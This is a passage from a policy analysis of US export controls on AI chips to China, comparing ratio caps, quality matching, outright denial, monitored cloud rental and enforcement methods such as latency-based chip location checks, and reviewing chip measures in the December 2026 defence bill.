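The charge does very little to counter the four practices. At 25 percent, it comes to between $6,250 and $12,500 on a chip priced at $25,000 to $50,000, and it would have raised at most $600 million from Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales last quarter. The rate is the same whether China buys ten thousand chips or a million, and the revenue gives Washington a reason to approve more sales, so the charge only loosely resembles the tax economists often recommend on sales that harm a third party. Beijing could also refund the charge to its own companies if it wanted the chips badly enough.

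### Capping the compute ratio

A cap on the ratio of installed American to Chinese compute would tie the number of chips sold to the thing that worries most critics. AI Frontiers suggests 8 or 9 to 1, and Moolenaar 10 to 1. The number of chips that exporters may sell is then:

**allowed imports = American stock ÷ target ratio − Chinese stock**

Suppose the United States has installed the equivalent of 20 million H200s and officials believe China has 2 million. The middle row of the table shows how many H200s each cap would allow based on that estimate. The other rows show the correct number if the estimate is off by 20% in either direction.

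| Actual Chinese stock | Actual ratio | Allowed at 8 to 1 | Allowed at 9 to 1 | Allowed at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 12.5 | 900,000 | 622,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 million | 10 | 500,000 | 222,000 | None |
| 2.4 million | 8.3 | 100,000 | None | None |

A 20% error in the estimate of China's stock changes the number of chips allowed under the 8-to-1 cap by 80%. If officials licensed 500,000 chips and then learned that China had started with 2.4 million, the ratio would be 6.9. A 20% error is modest, given that Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a spread more than twice as large as the 500,000 chips in question. The definition of China's stock matters just as much. If officials counted the roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, the total would be 2.67 million and none of the three caps would allow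 any sales.

Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies estimate China's compute once a year. AI Frontiers objects that they aren't set up for this kind of commercial work, and that a yearly figure would lock in a year of wrong decisions. Licensing chips in small lots, each with a fresh estimate, would reduce the damage, as would growth in American compute. In the example, the United States could get back from 6.9 to 8 in about half a year if it stopped selling and both countries' own compute kept growing at roughly recent rates, though China would keep the extra chips.

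The same growth makes a fixed ratio looser than it sounds. Suppose the American stock grows 2.5-fold in a year to 50 million, while China adds 1.9 million through domestic production and smuggling and reaches 3.9 million. An 8 to 1 cap would then allow 2.35 million H200s, and a 10 to 1 cap would allow 1.1 million. Both exceed the 850,000 that the January rule permits, which AI Frontiers and Moolenaar consider too lax. To limit sales, a ratio cap should probably be combined with a fixed maximum.

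A cap would give Nvidia a direct financial interest in stopping smugglers, because every smuggled chip that officials find reduces the number it may sell legally. A cap also protects the ratio against subsidies, because exporters have to sell less when Huawei makes more. But Huawei then gains the customers that exporters lose, which supporters of limited sales wanted to avoid. Beijing would also have good reason to hide its compute, since a low estimate would get it a larger quota, which it would be free to use or not.

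### Matching the quality of Chinese chips

Moolenaar and AI Frontiers would also limit the quality of the chips. They would compare each chip with what China can make in commercial quantities, whereas Washington now considers how far it is behind Nvidia's best. Exporters could sell chips that were at most slightly better than China's, a limit the House Select Committee on the CCP calls a "rolling technical threshold". BIS would judge chips by processing performance, performance relative to chip area, memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips.

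The H200 would probably fail a rule that allowed exports only of chips no better than China's own. According to AI Frontiers, it has 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. If the rule applied to every measure, it might exclude even the H20, which has low processing power but faster memory than the 910C.

It is hard to choose which Chinese chip the threshold should match. Huawei's most numerous chip in 2026 is the 950PR, which has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, so the threshold would have fallen if BIS had used the newer chip. The 910C depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If BIS counted it as a Chinese product, China could buy better American chips because Huawei had obtained foreign parts. Moolenaar's wording refers to chips that China can make domestically, which should exclude such cases, but officials would have to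 take Huawei's chips apart to apply it. Beijing could also raise the threshold by subsidising a good chip that made no commercial sense, although the requirement for commercial quantities would make this expensive.

The larger problem is that Beijing controls purchases. Supporters of matching want Nvidia to win orders that Huawei has the chips to fill, but Beijing can choose to let in the matched chips only when Huawei can't supply enough.

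Quality matching also needs a limit on the number of chips sold. Moolenaar warned of "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips", and the autumn's orders for more than 6 million RTX PRO 5500s illustrate his concern, even if Nvidia can fill only a small part of them.

### Refusing chips, memory and machines

A full ban on chip sales works soonest, because it reduces the compute China can install this year. Controls on high-bandwidth memory limit how many chips Huawei can finish over the next year or two, and controls on chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories can make later in the decade. The three depend on each other, because a chip ban alone would give Huawei a protected market that it would eventually fill, and machine controls alone would not stop China from buying H200s today.

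Current controls are loosest on chipmaking machines. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Washington has some power over ASML because the company's machines contain American technology. A ban on sales affects only new machines, but a ban on servicing would gradually reduce the output of the ones SMIC already has, since lithography machines need spare parts and visits from engineers to keep working well.

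Refusing to sell advanced chips to China is the only export policy that stops Beijing from choosing when to buy them. It also stops Beijing from asking Nvidia for technology in return for market access, but it does not prevent technology theft in California or Taiwan.

The ban's weakness is that it raises black-market prices, which rewards smugglers. It also makes subsidies cheaper for Beijing, because Huawei doesn't have to compete with Nvidia for customers. This hardly matters while a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output, but it would matter a lot if Chinese companies learned to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory and the controls on chipmaking machines failed.

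### Renting compute instead of selling it

When a customer rents chips, the operator keeps them and can cut off access. Moolenaar would let Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies, up to the same quality threshold as for sales. The companies would check who their customers were, log every job, and block military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model.

Much of this is practical because an operator sees who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. It may not be able to see what a job computes, but training a frontier model uses thousands of chips for weeks, which is hard to miss. A determined lab could divide the work among several front companies and data centres, though slow links between distant sites would make this inefficient. Inference is easier to disguise because the customer can split it into small jobs.

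A lab that has rented 15,000 chips for three months can download the finished model and keep it even if its access to the chips is later cut off. Renting therefore gives Washington control over future compute but not over models that already exist. The January rule's restriction on passing on trained models is meant to address this, and it would be easier to enforce against a cloud operator in Japan than against a company in Hangzhou.

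Renting does rather well against the four practices. The chips stay where they are if someone checks on them, and customers learn how to train models without learning how to make chips. Beijing can't hold up rented chips at customs, although it could subsidise the rent or forbid its companies to rent. Renting also keeps developers on Nvidia's software, which is what supporters of selling say they want. The November rule requires licences for large rentals, so Washington could now run such a system by approving some of them. Doing so without checks would be risky. Before November, operators had no duty to identify their customers to BIS, and some companies that appeared to be renting out chips may have been smuggling them.

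### Enforcement

All of these policies need someone to know where the chips are. The cheapest method is to ask the chip. A server at a known location sends it a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

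**greatest possible distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km**

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A chip in neighbouring Johor can answer in one or two. Smugglers can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but they can't make the reply arrive sooner than light allows.

Location checks have limits. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, though inspectors would have good reason to visit if it stopped responding for months. The checks also don't show who is using the chip remotely. CNAS suggests that they could flag chips that move to military sites, but network delays are too irregular to distinguish one building in Beijing from another. Location checks are therefore much better at detecting chips moved from Malaysia to China than chips transferred within China.

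According to Faisal, Nvidia said on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Beijing's complaints about backdoors suggest that Chinese buyers of licensed chips would resist similar software.

Software matters partly because BIS is small. It expected the January rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, and officials would have to check each one's claims about factory capacity, customers and security in another country.

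Penalties are harsh on paper. The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison for a criminal violation, and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. At November's prices, a smuggler could make $2.8 million on a server that sells for $3.4 million and risk a fine of $6.8 million. Fines alone would make this unprofitable only if the chance of paying one were above about 41%:

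2.8 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 0.41

Very few smugglers have faced any penalty, and BIS can't easily collect fines from a trader in Shenzhen. Nvidia, Supermicro, TSMC and the banks that finance data centres are within its reach and have a great deal to lose. Making them responsible for checking suspicious customers would probably deter more smuggling than raising fines on the smugglers. Prosecutors are also becoming more active. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) links to its report on a federal indictment alleging that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, though Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

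The United States also needs allies to enforce its controls, because the chips come from Taiwan, many of the machines that make them come from the Netherlands and Japan, and smugglers have started to look to Europe. An ally that loses business because of American controls will want Washington to follow them too.

### The policies compared

| Policy | Illicit acquisition | Coerced technology transfer | Subsidies | State control of purchases |
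|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule | BIS can't follow chips inside China | Little risk with finished chips | No response | Beijing takes only what it lacks |
| Ratio cap | Smuggled chips reduce legal sales, if officials find them | Little risk | Protects the ratio but leaves Huawei the orders | Beijing can leave the quota unused |
| Quality matching | Foreign parts in Huawei's chips can raise the threshold | Little risk | Beijing can fund a better chip to raise the threshold | Beijing admits matched chips only in a shortage |
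| Denial of chips, memory and machines | Raises smugglers' profits and doesn't stop theft | Nvidia has no market access to bargain for | Huawei keeps the market but expands more slowly | Beijing has nothing to choose from |
| Monitored rental | Chips stay put, but front companies can rent them | Tenants learn to train models, not to make chips | Beijing can pay the rent | Import quotas don't apply, but Beijing can forbid renting |
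| Stronger enforcement | Raises the cost and risk of smuggling | Helps only against theft | No effect | No effect |

Enforcement can be added to any of the other policies, several of which also combine well with each other. The most important bills in Congress mix denial, rental controls and enforcement.

### The bills in Congress

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the final text of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which includes three chip measures. The House could vote within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures in the final text are very likely to become law.

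- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and would require the Commerce Department to license remote access.
- **The Chip Security Act** would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and would give allies 150 days to bring in similar controls.

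None of these measures would ban the H200. The January rule would remain, but Congress would review each licence. If the review works like the one for arms sales, Congress would have to pass a resolution to block a licence, and the president could veto it. Congress has never overridden a veto to block an arms sale. The ban on Blackwells would change little at first, because the US doesn't license them for China now. Its benefit is that until about mid-2028, no president could allow their sale to China as a concession at a summit.

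Negotiators softened the MATCH Act. Faisal reports that an earlier version would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new version would require them to get American permission. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the act would still stop exports of several important tools that China can buy today.

The Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a lot of discretion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims any legal expertise but points out two gaps in the version that a House committee passed in March. First, the department could choose "periodic" inspections instead of location checks, which would give a smuggler time to move chips back before the inspectors came. Second, the department would have a year to act. The point about inspections seems right, and surprise visits look like the minimum after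 Nvidia's trouble finding Megaspeed's chips.

The package doesn't include the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to strip the Act from the 2025 defence bill. Republican senator Jim Banks, who leads the OVERWATCH effort, complained at Huang's hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and that Huang now said he supported it. The January rule's supply condition partly overlaps with the Act, but it relies on the exporter's own certificate.

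The scandal over Huang helped advance the chip measures. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly backed them on 3 December, the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged Congress to leave chip controls out of the bill, arguing that they would harm the American industry. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

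If the chip measures were dropped from the bill, they would lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to start again. Their prospects would still be good, because Democrats will control both houses and Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, backs all three measures. But a new bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house, and it would not be attached to a defence bill that nobody wants to veto. If the measures pass now, the new Congress will mainly oversee how the Commerce Department carries them out, and it will have to decide by 2028 whether to extend the Blackwell ban.

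### What each side should prefer if it is wrong

People who favour selling assume that China can make enough chips without Nvidia. If it can't, each sale adds to China's computing power, and they should prefer monitored rental, which keeps Chinese developers on CUDA and lets Washington withdraw access later. Their other main assumption is that sales make China dependent on American chips. If Beijing limits imports so tightly that this doesn't happen, a standing offer to sell mostly benefits Beijing, and Washington would do better to trade a fixed number of chips for something it wants, such as rare earths.

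The case against selling depends on Chinese factories failing to meet demand. If Huawei solves its memory problem and can fill its orders, refusing to sell older chips withholds very little from China and shuts Nvidia out of a market. The natural fallback would then be selling chips matched in quality to China's own, while keeping controls on chipmaking machines and the best chips. If Huawei still can't meet demand but huge numbers of chips are smuggled in, the first remedy is better enforcement. If that also fails, a limited number of legal sales might at least replace some smuggled chips and let Washington know who has the ones sold legally.

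The weakest premise in the case for a limit is that officials can measure the ratio. If they can't measure it to within about 20%, a fixed number of chips is much easier to administer, because BIS knows how many chips it has licensed even when it doesn't know how many China has. If the danger is that one Chinese lab gathers enough chips for a decisive model, supporters of a limit should want one on each buyer as well as on the country. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent alone. If China already has nearly enough compute for such a model, no ratio is safe, and supporters of a limit should oppose sales altogether.
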